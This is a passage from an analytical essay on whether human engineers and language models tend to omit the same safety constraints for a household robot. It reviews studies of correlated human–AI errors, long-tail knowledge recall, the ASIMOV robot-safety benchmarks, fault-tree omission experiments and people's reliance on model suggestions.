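| Which reply a user preferred (412) | 53.9% | 46.6% | 29.6% | 25.1% |
| Whether a message is deceptive (371) | 53.1% | 53.4% | 38.5% | 28.4% |
| Facts that need a web search (240) | 19.6% | 18.8% | 8.8% | 3.7% |

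Joint errors exceed the chance rate on all five. Across all eight sources, about four-fifths of the excess remains after adjusting for differences in difficulty between the sources. The one exception is a set of 58 questions about when to treat groups of people differently, which people did very badly on and Sonnet did well on. There, people and Sonnet were wrong on the same question slightly less often than chance would predict (8.6% against 9.6%).

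Wrong answer keys are another possible cause. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a person and a model who both answer correctly will both be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues accepted only sources whose answers were at least 90% accurate, so up to 10% of a source's answers could be wrong. They call one official answer debatable, namely that a household robot should refuse to slice a potato "without guidance".

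Suppose that one in ten answers in the key is wrong and that people's and Sonnet's errors are otherwise unrelated. On the household tasks, which have only two possible answers, both would appear wrong about 8.8% of the time. That would explain nearly two-thirds of the difference between 3.3% and 11.7%. Across the full set of questions, the same assumption would raise the expected 13.0% by between one and five points, depending on how many possible answers the questions have. Faulty keys might account for much of the overlap on household tasks, but probably not all of it in the full set.

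The participants were not engineers or safety specialists. Shi and colleagues also chose sources on which both people and models make mistakes, so the error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary questions. Taking the most common of three answers removes mistakes that only one person makes and keeps those that several people share, so the correlation between a single person and a model might well be lower.

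### What people caught on the household tasks

The household tasks are the closest to the tea robot. Each describes something a robot might do at home, and the participant decides whether the robot should do it or refuse. Among the tasks that spell out the objects and actions, excluding the longest ones, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. On safe tasks, Sonnet correctly accepted 15 that people refused, and people correctly accepted one that Sonnet refused.

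This pattern suggests that people were more willing than Sonnet to refuse tasks. They caught more dangers but also stopped more harmless tasks, which could happen even if people and Sonnet recognised the same hazards and differed only in how much risk they would tolerate. Gemini, the other model, had a different threshold. People caught 20 unsafe tasks that Gemini accepted, and Gemini caught eight that people accepted, while the counts for safe tasks were almost equal (13 and 14). How well people catch what a model misses therefore depends partly on the model.

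People caught many dangers that Sonnet missed, while Sonnet caught almost none that people missed. However, the full study had only 11 unassisted participants for its 640 household tasks, so a few unusually cautious people could have influenced the result.

The cultural questions show a different kind of correction. Participants marked several statements per question as true or false, and exactly one statement was true in 1,141 of the 1,227 questions. I compared the answers on which Sonnet and the people disagreed. When Sonnet had marked more than one statement true, the people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. When it had marked exactly one, Sonnet was right 133 times and the people 20 times. The people were mostly rejecting false statements that Sonnet had accepted, as a reviewer does when striking needless constraints from a model's list. This is useful, but it doesn't supply anything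 the model left out. A score that combines false additions with omissions can make people and models look complementary even if neither finds many of the items the other overlooks.

### Forecasting errors

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compares errors that vary in size, rather than being simply right or wrong, in forecasts by humans and by GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Some forecasts answered ForecastBench questions about future events, and others predicted the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on the survey experiments.

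The figure of 0.963 probably overstates how alike the forecasters were. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, two forecasters' errors rise and fall together because the same outcome enters both. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and another gives it 40%. If it happens, their errors are −0.7 and −0.6. If it doesn't, their errors are 0.3 and 0.4. Now suppose half of the events happened and each forecaster's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.2. Even if the two sets of estimates were unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, the errors would have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86. The survey result is less striking, but it may be a better guide to shared misjudgment.

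Byun and Wilder's main question is when a person can safely use a model's forecasts without knowing how good they are. If the model's forecasts rise and fall with the truth to at least some known degree, and its errors tend to go in the opposite direction from the person's, there is always a way to combine the two that beats the person alone. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, a guaranteed improvement requires

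γ < δ × v

where γ is the largest covariance that the two sets of errors might have, δ is the smallest covariance that the model's forecasts might have with the truth, and v is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that the truth doesn't explain. The improvement in squared error that the person can then count on is (δv − γ)² divided by the variance of the model's forecasts.

For example, take δ = 0.5, v = 0.4 and a variance of 1. If the errors are unrelated, the guaranteed improvement is 0.2² = 0.04. A shared error of γ = 0.1 cuts it to 0.01, and γ = 0.2 cuts it to zero. Because v is smaller for better forecasters, even a little overlap can remove the guarantee for a skilled one.

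This result is too pessimistic for lists. Averaging a good forecast with a bad one can make it worse, but if an engineer finishes a list first and keeps every entry, adding a model's constraints can't increase the number of omissions. Shared omissions only reduce the benefit of asking the model. The combined list may still contain needless constraints and take longer to check.

Byun and Wilder also tried to make the model err differently by changing its instructions. On ForecastBench, the correlation rose from 0.963 to 0.995 when they asked the model to predict and correct people's mistakes, and to 0.985 when they showed it people's reasons and asked for a different line of thought. Asking it to argue against the likely view worked best, reducing the correlation to 0.498 on ForecastBench and from 0.216 to −0.338 on the survey experiments. By their count, the correlation became negative only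 in this last case, out of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

The contrarian prompt made the model's own forecasts of the survey experiments less accurate, raising their mean squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351. But combining them with the human forecasts gave an error about 6% lower than that of the bias-adjusted human forecasts alone. This small gain was the largest from any prompt on that task. Byun and Wilder conclude that prompting is unreliable and that developers may have to train models to supply what people lack.

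An engineer could similarly ask a model for the constraints that other people would forget. These experiments don't show whether that would work, because a forecaster can only raise or lower a number, while an author can name something new. It would still be worth checking whether the model's answers differ from what people propose, since asking for something different sometimes brought the model's errors closer to people's.

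### Errors that models share

Someone who worries that a model shares an engineer's blind spots might consult a second model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models differ from one another. It used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, Helm.

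Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. On Helm, each question has three wrong answers, so random guesses among them would match a third of the time. The models' average was 60%. On the other leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those with different makers and designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer almost every time both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

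This measure does not translate directly to omissions, because two models can give different wrong answers to a question but can leave out a constraint in only one way. For a specification, the relevant overlap is how often both are wrong, whether or not their answers match, as in the comparison between Sonnet and Gemini. Those two models' errors were more similar to each other than a model's were to people's, which is consistent with Kim and colleagues' results. The comparison of specialists and models assessing medical papers provides similar evidence from open-ended answers. Kim and colleagues also cite work by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

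Shared errors also make it risky to use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct when it made the same ones. Similarly, a model judging whether a list of constraints is complete could approve a list that omits the dog because it would have omitted the dog too.

Running the same model again may add even less than running a different one. In 30 repeated runs on two of the medical papers, GPT-5 gave the same answers to multiple-choice and rating questions about 92% of the time. Free-form lists probably vary more, since both the items and their wording can change.

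### From wrong answers to missing constraints

To give a sense of scale, suppose that an engineer and a model each omit 24 of the 100 constraints that the tea robot needs, and that their omissions have the correlation of 0.41 that Shi and colleagues found for wrong answers. The expected share of joint omissions would be

0.24² + 0.41 × 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.132

or about 13 constraints, compared with fewer than six if the omissions were unrelated. This is close to the earlier example in which the same 20 constraints were hard for both authors. Two models with a correlation of 0.60 would both omit about 17.

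The 13 is not a reliable estimate of joint omissions, because answering a question about a danger only requires recognising it, while writing a specification requires proposing constraints unprompted. Joint omissions could be rarer than joint errors if people and models recognise the same dangers but think of different ones when writing. They could also be more common, if both recognise that a tilted cup is dangerous but never think to mention it.

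An author can also reduce omissions by writing a longer list, which a multiple-choice question doesn't allow. The medical study is a better guide in this respect because it let authors write as much as they liked, but its reference list came from the specialists' own answers. None of these studies therefore combines the most suitable kind of task with an independent reference.

Even so, human and model omissions are probably related. Errors coincided more than chance would predict on most of Shi and colleagues' sources and on both of Byun and Wilder's sets of forecasts. Some questions are harder for both people and models, and some constraints are probably harder for both to think of. An engineer who multiplies the two omission rates will therefore probably underestimate the remaining risk.

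The overlap was also far from complete. People correctly answered more than a third of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, and Sonnet correctly answered about two-fifths of those that people got wrong. For the household tasks, however, people identified nearly all the extra dangers, so an average over many subjects may be a poor guide to what a model would add to a list of household hazards.

Little of this evidence specifically supports the shared-text explanation. A person and a model can both fail a question about deception because the message is ambiguous, or a question about a distant culture because they know little about it. Neither failure depends on the answer being common knowledge that nobody writes down. To test the explanation, researchers would have to compare constraints that are equally easy to understand but differ in how often people write about them, and check whether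 joint omissions are more common for those written about less.

It is also unclear whether an engineer should ask a model or a colleague. Shi and colleagues compared people with models and models with each other, but didn't report a correlation between two separate groups of people. The medical study did compare specialists with one another, but its overlap scores show no clear advantage for either choice.

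## Whether the constraints both miss are the rare and serious ones

If the constraints that people and models both miss are mostly rare and serious, a list that looks nearly complete may still lack the most important ones. Whether this is so depends on how often a hazard occurs, how bad the result is, and whether anyone has written about it.

### Rare is not the same as unwritten

A rare hazard can still be well documented, because reporting bias probably favours dramatic accidents. If a kettle sets a kitchen on fire, the fire service writes a report and a newspaper may run the story, but when one almost slides off the counter, someone pushes it back and tells nobody.

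Most injuries leave little record either. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 62 million injuries in the United States in 2023. The National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) collects roughly 500,000 short accounts of injuries a year from the emergency departments of about 100 American hospitals, or fewer than one for every hundred injuries. It doesn't capture near misses, because nobody goes to hospital for them.

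The tea robot's constraints therefore fit a grid better than a single scale from common to rare.

| | Written | Unwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Keep off the hot stove | Do not put the cup down behind someone's elbow |
| Rare | Do not set a hot glass cup on cold stone | Put no weight on the loose shelf |

The elbow example replaces the upright cup here because roboticists now use the cup as a stock example. The grid doesn't show severity, which can vary within every cell. For example, the elbow might spill hot tea on a toddler, while the shelf might drop an empty cup on a carpet.

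On the shared-text view, joint omissions fall mainly in the unwritten column, whether they are common or rare. If people and models fail differently, both should miss only the constraints in that column that the person doesn't know about. Under Siddique's argument about the order of work, joint omissions could fall in any cell, and the argument about the limits of lists implies only that the bottom right cell will never be empty. None of the four views predicts that joint omissions are the most severe hazards.

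### Facts that models store but don't recall

Breaux and Singhal based their prediction about unvoiced needs on the finding that models do better on subjects with more training documents. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this with two large sets of factual questions. For each question, they counted the documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

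Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions with few relevant documents are simply harder. They trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell most on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on those with few, because the model did badly on them both times. The documents themselves therefore seem to account for much of the difference in accuracy.

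People, by contrast, did best on the questions with the fewest documents. But they had the relevant text in front of them, unlike an engineer writing a specification from memory, so the comparison can't show whether engineers forget the same rare facts as models.

A second model may not help much with these facts either. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to the same questions in five collections of text. The counts had rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so a subject with few documents in one collection usually had few in the others.

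They also estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times as many as BLOOM, to do well on rare facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that far fewer parameters were enough to store such facts, at least those in Wikipedia. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. To test storage, they showed a model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to supply the rest. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage, in two phrasings and in both directions, and a model had to be right most of the time on all four questions.

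GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored between 95% and 98% of the facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least visited pages | Most visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled at once | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled after thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% |

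"Thinking", where the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, helped more with facts from the little-visited pages, although a gap of about 12 points remained.

GPT-5 also recalled fewer stored facts when the question reversed the order of the original text (74%) than when it followed that order (82.9%). With multiple-choice answers, reversed questions were no harder for the models. Writing a specification may often require recall in the reversed direction. For example, an accident report starts from an injury and explains what caused it, but an author specifying an errand has to start from the errand and think of the injury.

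These results fit the earlier guess about the hot glass cup, that a model might accept the warning but not produce it unprompted. They probably also make unprompted recall look easier than it is, because every question named something connected with the answer. A request for the constraints on carrying tea might not mention glass or stone.

These facts are also not especially rare, since each appears in an encyclopedia. Page visits measure how many people read about a subject, not how many write about it. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) covers more obscure material, including niche expertise and facts that rarely appear online, and describes models as weak at retaining infrequent knowledge. Both accounts could be right if models store most of Wikipedia but lose much of what only a few documents mention.

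Tests of rare knowledge also measure little of a model's completeness. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) points out that these tests usually assume one correct answer, so they don't show how many different accounts of a fact a model can recall. A request for constraints has many correct answers, and a model can give several good ones and still omit the one that would have prevented an accident.

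An author also has to judge which possible accidents are likely enough to deserve a constraint. *Event knowledge in large language models* tested five older models, released between 2018 and 2023, on a similar judgment. It compared the probabilities that each model assigned to two sentences with the same words in a different order. When one sentence described a possible event and the other an impossible one, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", the models gave the possible event a higher probability in 93% to 98% of pairs. When one event was likely and the other merely unlikely, such as the nanny tutoring the boy and the boy tutoring the nanny, they gave the likely event a higher probability in only 74% to 84% of pairs. People's ratings were higher for the likely event in 95% of these pairs.

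Most accidents are unlikely rather than impossible, so this weakness could matter for specifications. But accuracy on the unlikely events rose steadily with model size, and current models may no longer have the weakness. The probability of a sentence also depends on its wording, so it is only a rough measure of what a model has learned about the event.

### Turning injury records into tests

Hospital records contain many accidents that an engineer would not think of. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses these records to build part of ASIMOV, a set of safety tests for the models that control robots.

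Sermanet and colleagues began with 338,265 NEISS cases from 2023. The accounts are very short. One says that a 56-year-old woman cut her finger while cleaning kitchen tongs, but doesn't explain how. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a fuller scene for each case, usually from the injured person's point of view and sometimes from a bystander's, such as a parent's. It then wrote actions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one scene, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, a kitchen slicer with an exposed blade, and the action is to forget the guard. Because some injuries are much more common than others, the researchers adjusted the mix of cases. They also made some questions harder by having a model add a detail that reversed the right answer.

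People labelled a sample of the actions as desirable or undesirable. With no safety rules in their prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the labels about 90% of the time. But an instruction to forget the guard already points to the danger, so the test measures whether models recognise a danger, not whether they would raise it themselves.

### Rules from a model's imagination

Sermanet and colleagues also generated lists of rules for robots, which they call constitutions, from pictures rather than from the injury records. The list is part of the prompt for a robot's model.

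Gemini starts with an ordinary frame from a video of a robot or a person doing an everyday task. It suggests an addition that would make the scene dangerous, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator adds it. Gemini then describes several situations that fit the new picture, writes good and bad instructions for each, and writes rules against the bad ones. For the chainsaw picture, it wrote a rule against ever pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. In one method of assembling a list, the model goes through thousands of these rules and keeps only those that the list doesn't already cover and that create no ethical conflict.

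A model amends a rule by generating a situation in which following it would be wrong, then rewriting the rule to cover that situation. It repeats this until it can't find another exception or reaches a set number of rounds. For example, Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would rule out life-saving surgery. The amended law instead allows the robot to minimise harm.

The scores below show how often Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments of instructions matched people's across all the ASIMOV tests. In the reversed condition, the prompt told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey the rules, so success depended more on the rules. Without rules, the model answered a slightly different question, namely whether the instruction was undesirable.

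| Rules in the prompt | Ordinary | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, ten amendments | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Nine rules by the company Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| Anthropic's nine rules, ten amendments | 87.9% | 74.0% | 80.9% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, five amendments | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
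| 128 generated rules, ten amendments | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Amendment raised the average for the 32 generated rules from 68.7% to 80.6%. Before amendment, those rules did worse than Asimov's laws, which he wrote for a 1942 story. Amendment made Asimov's laws worse, so it doesn't always help. The best generated list has the highest average in the table, but mostly because of the reversed condition. In ordinary use, it scored about the same as Anthropic's amended rules. It was nearly 300,000 characters long, far more than most people would read carefully before approving a household robot.

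On the injury questions alone, six generated rules raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's agreement with people from 89.7% to 94.7%, while Asimov's laws lowered it to 87.6%. The rules evidently helped with accidents that were not used to generate them. The gain was smaller with GPT-4 Turbo, from 90.6% to 93.2%, and the test included only 163 human labels.

A danger that the raters and the model both overlook doesn't lower the score, as with any reference that people make. The rules cover dangers that Gemini could imagine in a picture. One was a chainsaw on a table, a dramatic hazard that is unlikely in a kitchen. A single example can't show that Gemini prefers dramatic hazards, but any such preference would carry over into the rules. Some rules were needless, such as one against touching door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues recommend that people edit the lists for each setting,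 and a resident who did so could add the loose shelf.

### Harms that only a robot would cause

NEISS covers injuries that people suffer in ordinary life, often with everyday products. A model can learn from it that hot tea scalds, but much less about harms that arise because a robot is carrying the tea. A person who scalds their own hand puts the cup down, but a robot that feels no pain may keep pouring. A robot whose software freezes may hold a hot cup over a child's head for an hour. A resident with poor balance might lean on the robot's arm as if it were a banister. Emergency departments won't have many records of such accidents until more households have robots. Jindal and colleagues argue for generating test scenarios instead, because these accident reports are scarce and people would be harmed while we waited for more.

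The researchers' own set of tests, ASIMOV-2.0, appeared in September 2025. A second model now checks each generated scenario and sends weak ones back for revision. Five people answer every question, and the researchers discard scenarios on which they disagree too much. The set contains 319 written scenarios based on NEISS, 287 generated videos, and 164 pictures paired with a limit on what a robot may do.

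In one written scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to choose the likeliest injury from four options, rate its severity, and judge what a proposed action would change. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 chose the right injury in 92.3% of cases on average. The best models scored 74% on judging the effect of an action and 66% on rating how severe the injury would be after it. They also did worse with video than with text, and GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 points lower.

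In the picture tests, the researchers gave the models a limit, such as a maximum weight or the shape of the gripper, and asked them to point to objects the robot could safely handle. The models pointed to at least one forbidden object between 38.6% and 75% of the time. Errors were most common for rules about grippers, so the researchers suggest that the models were trained on too little information about the limits of robot hardware.

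The contrast with the 92.3% is suggestive, but the two tests differed in format as well as subject. The models answered multiple-choice questions about human accidents, but had to find objects in pictures for robot accidents. The prompt also stated the robot's limits, so the second test measured whether the models applied a known constraint, not whether they would propose it themselves. Training one model on 200 further examples gave it a lower violation rate than any of the major models, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in applying the limits rather than in a deep gap in knowledge. All of these models are now at least a year old.

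The hazards of industrial robots have been documented for longer than those of household robots. Jindal and colleagues drew their limits partly from international standards for factory robots, which describe hazards such as crushing and excessive force. An engineer or a model can learn from those standards, but they don't cover household hazards such as injuring a toddler or a sleeping dog.

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. It lists missing rare hazards as a recurring problem with models that work from a prompt alone. It also states that severe harm can arise from rare or indirect scenarios and from interactions between parts of a system.

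In their example, a software update changes how an infusion pump, which delivers a drug at a controlled rate, detects a blocked tube. At low flow, the alarm sounds later than before, and nurses who rely on it don't notice that the patient is receiving too little of the drug. The software, the alarm and the nurses may each behave as somebody expected, but the combination causes harm, much as with the lamp cord and the pitcher. A model could infer such a hazard if it had all the facts, but a manufacturer may keep the relevant ones in private design files and complaint records.

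Whether a specification mentions a hazard therefore depends on who writes it. The manufacturer's engineer may have a report that has never been available to any public model. If the engineer reads it, the engineer and the model are less likely to omit the same constraint.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues don't measure how severe the missed hazards are or compare them with those that models find. Their review shows that other researchers have noticed models missing rare hazards, but not that these hazards were more serious than the common ones or that human analysts missed them too.

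### Are unwritten hazards the most severe?

The argument that the constraints both miss are the rare and serious ones starts with new kinds of interaction between robots and households. If nobody has seen an interaction before, neither a person nor a model can learn about it from a record, and nobody has built a safeguard against it. Manufacturers fit guards to mandolines and cleaners put up wet-floor signs because people have been hurt in those ways before. An equally dangerous hazard without such a safeguard will do more damage.

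On the other hand, serious accidents attract investigators, lawyers and journalists, so severe hazards should be more likely to leave a written account than minor ones such as a stained carpet. ASIMOV-2.0 offers some support for this, as raters judged the likely injury to be moderate or severe in 281 of its 319 written scenarios (88%). That is partly because the scenarios are based on emergency department injuries, and people go there with their worse injuries. But Jindal and colleagues also adjusted the mix of injuries and selected for challenging scenarios, so the figure is weak evidence about accident records in general.

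A simple model shows how both arguments can be right. Let q be the chance that one accident of a given kind produces an account that the public can read, and let n be the number of times it has happened. If each accident has the same independent chance, the probability that the hazard is still unwritten is

(1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose that a severe accident has a 50% chance of producing a published account and a minor one has a 0.1% chance. The chance that nobody has published an account is 3% after five severe accidents, but still 90% after 100 minor ones. For a product as old as the kettle, the hazards that nobody has written about should therefore be mostly minor. A new household robot has not yet caused any of the harms peculiar to it, so there are no accidents to report, and its severe hazards are as likely to be unwritten as its minor ones.

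On this model, a new robot's severe hazards are therefore as likely as its mild ones to go undocumented, so its undocumented hazards are about as severe as its hazards in general. They are worse only if they also lack safeguards, which isn't certain because some safeguards work even against hazards nobody has documented. For example, a robot that can't push hard will do less damage in a collision that nobody foresaw.

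The value of q also depends on whether findings are published. A manufacturer may investigate a serious accident thoroughly but keep the findings private. When reports do become public, a later model could learn from them, but they come after the harm. Gangopadhyay and colleagues mention TruDi, a surgical device. Reports of patient injuries and of errors in locating the device's position appeared after the manufacturer had added AI functions, although the reports did not identify AI as the cause.

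Rarity also offsets severity when the aim is to reduce total harm. An accident that happens once in 100,000 errands must be 200 times as harmful as one that happens once in 500 to do the same damage overall. An engineer who assumes that the constraints models and authors both miss all guard against rare disasters could spend weeks on cracked glass cups and overlook more common accidents, such as those involving the elbow.

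For hazards that people and robots share, such as heat and sharp edges, the constraints that both language models and human authors miss are unlikely to be mostly severe. These hazards have long been documented, and models recognise most of them when asked. There is too little evidence to say whether the same holds for hazards that only robots face.

To settle the question, researchers could extend the study of engineers and models proposed earlier by measuring each hazard's severity, frequency and documentation separately. They could use a method like Kandpal and colleagues' to count the documents that had already described each hazard. Injury reports leave out near misses, so the robots could log every dropped object and unexpected contact.

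The researchers could then take hazards that occur about equally often and compare the constraints both missed with those that at least one author had listed. If the joint omissions led to worse injuries, that would support the claim that shared omissions are the serious ones. If the injuries were no worse but fewer documents mentioned the hazards, the problem would be a lack of documentation, and engineers would do better to look for ordinary hazards that nobody bothers to mention than to imagine disasters.

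## Whether reading a model's list makes people miss more

If Siddique is right, an engineer who would have included the dog when working alone may leave it out after reading a model's list that doesn't mention it. The effect could be large. In the earlier example of 100 constraints, where 20 are hard only for the engineer and a different 20 only for the model, the two have an average of 3.8 omissions in common when they work separately. Suppose that reading the model's list first halves the engineer's chance of including any constraint that isn't on it. For the 20 that are hard for the model, that chance falls from 0.9 to 0.45, which gives 20 × 0.8 × 0.55 = 8.8 shared omissions. The 20 that are hard for the engineer add 20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8, and the other 60 add 60 × 0.1 × 0.55 = 3.3. The total is 13.9, about the same as the 13.6 when the same 20 constraints are hard for both and they work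 separately.

Even so, the engineer working alone would have omitted 24. A reviewer can therefore "miss more" in one sense but not in another. They may find fewer of the constraints the model omitted than they would have found alone, yet finish with a list that has no more gaps than the one they would have written without the model.

### The car that won't start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), the classic experiment on reading an incomplete list, studied diagrams that sort the things that could go wrong into categories. The example was a car that fails to start. The full tree had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems".

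They showed this tree to 93 college students. Another 29 students saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. They told every student that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities. The students then divided 100 delayed trips among the branches they could see.

Students with the full tree blamed the starting system for 19.5 of the 100 delays, the ignition for 14.4, mischief for 5.1 and "all other problems" for 7.8. Students whose tree lacked the first three of these branches should therefore have put about 46.8 delays under "other" if they noticed the omission. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that they put 14 there.

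| Who answered, and what was missing | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" if they had allowed for the gap | "Other" as they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 44.1 | 21.5 |

People shifted most of the missing branches' share to the branches that were still listed. For instance, the number of delays they attributed to the battery rose from 26 to 43. A second study had the same result, and people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. A short list of hazards for the tea robot might likewise make the errand look safer than it is.

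Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. But the mechanics did a little better, moving about 41% of the missing share into "other" when the same three branches were missing, compared with 16% for the students. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one, but a later experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found a similar pattern. People who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't allow fully for what was missing.

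Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations, which they call availability, ambiguity and credibility. Under availability, people may not think of the missing causes, so a warning that a model's list is incomplete wouldn't help much. Under ambiguity, they may count a missing cause under a remaining branch, as someone might count a faulty starter motor as an engine problem, so little would be missing. Under credibility, they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, which would be most worrying for a list from a model with a reputation for having read everything.

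The results show that people's judgments depend heavily on which causes someone else has listed, even when they are told that the list is incomplete. The experiment doesn't show that readers would have named the missing branches without a tree in front of them, because they estimated shares and didn't add branches, and no group drew its own tree before seeing one. The full tree also may not be the right standard, since people may give too much weight to a cause just because it has its own branch.

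### Answering with a model's help

Shi and colleagues found that people working without help made many of the same errors as models. They also collected answers from people who had a model's help, using two methods. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason, and the person chose the final answer. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid Sonnet's confidence in each, so that people wouldn't just pick the one it was most confident in. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the person, who could also change Gemini's answers.

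Overall accuracy stayed about the same because two large changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Three-person committees were right on 62.5% of questions without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. The last two columns of the table are calculated from figures that Shi and colleagues report.

| | People right where the model was wrong | People right where the model was right | Both wrong, out of all questions |
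|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with Sonnet, no help | 36.7% | 76% | 22% |
| Compared with Sonnet, candidates shown | 20.6% | 84% | 28% |
| Compared with Gemini, no help | 36.2% | 78% | 23% |
| Compared with Gemini, subtasks shown | 21.8% | 89% | 29% |

If people's errors were unrelated to the model's, the person and the model would both be wrong on 13% or 14% of questions in every row. People with help made about as many errors as people without it, but more of their errors were ones the model had also made. We would expect this pattern if the overlap arose after people received help.

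When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another one was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception, and 16% on questions about which reply a user preferred. They didn't know which candidate Sonnet ranked first, so they can't have been deferring to the ranking. Perhaps Sonnet gave better-sounding reasons for the answer it favoured, or perhaps the same wrong answers appealed to people anyway. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so participants were mostly reviewing a finished draft, as an engineer does in model-first review.

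The result most relevant to the tea robot concerns detailed plans for household tasks. People correctly rejected 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks. With help, they also correctly accepted more of the safe plans, so the help may have made them more willing to accept plans without making them worse at seeing dangers.

Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational and don't show what the help caused. The people who had help may have differed from those who didn't. Each method also used only one model, so nobody can tell whether the method or the model made the difference. The assistants had no web search, while the models in the comparison had it for two of the eight sources. This may partly explain why accuracy fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's help on one of those two, the factual questions that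 need a search.

Still, a fall of 14 to 16 points with both methods is unlikely to be chance, and it fits the loss of independence that Amoei and colleagues fear in hospitals. It is unclear how far the effect carries over to lists, because a reviewer can accept every entry on a model's list and still add the dog, whereas someone who accepts a model's wrong answer has to give up their own.

### Forecasters after ChatGPT

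If people adopt models' errors wherever models are available, the effect might appear in public forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for it on Metaculus, a website that combines people's estimates of the probability of future events into a community forecast.

Spiro first had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each forecast 568 questions that had already been settled. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. It was 0.78 after he removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. He concludes that the three act almost as a single forecaster. But part of this correlation is an artefact of calculating every model's error from the same outcome, as is part of Byun and Wilder's figure of 0.963. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which is only fair if the human studies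 calculated errors in the same way.

He then asked whether the community had moved towards the models. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, he took the last community forecast before that month and the first one after 1 February 2023, and fitted the equation

change in forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂ × (model forecast − earlier forecast)

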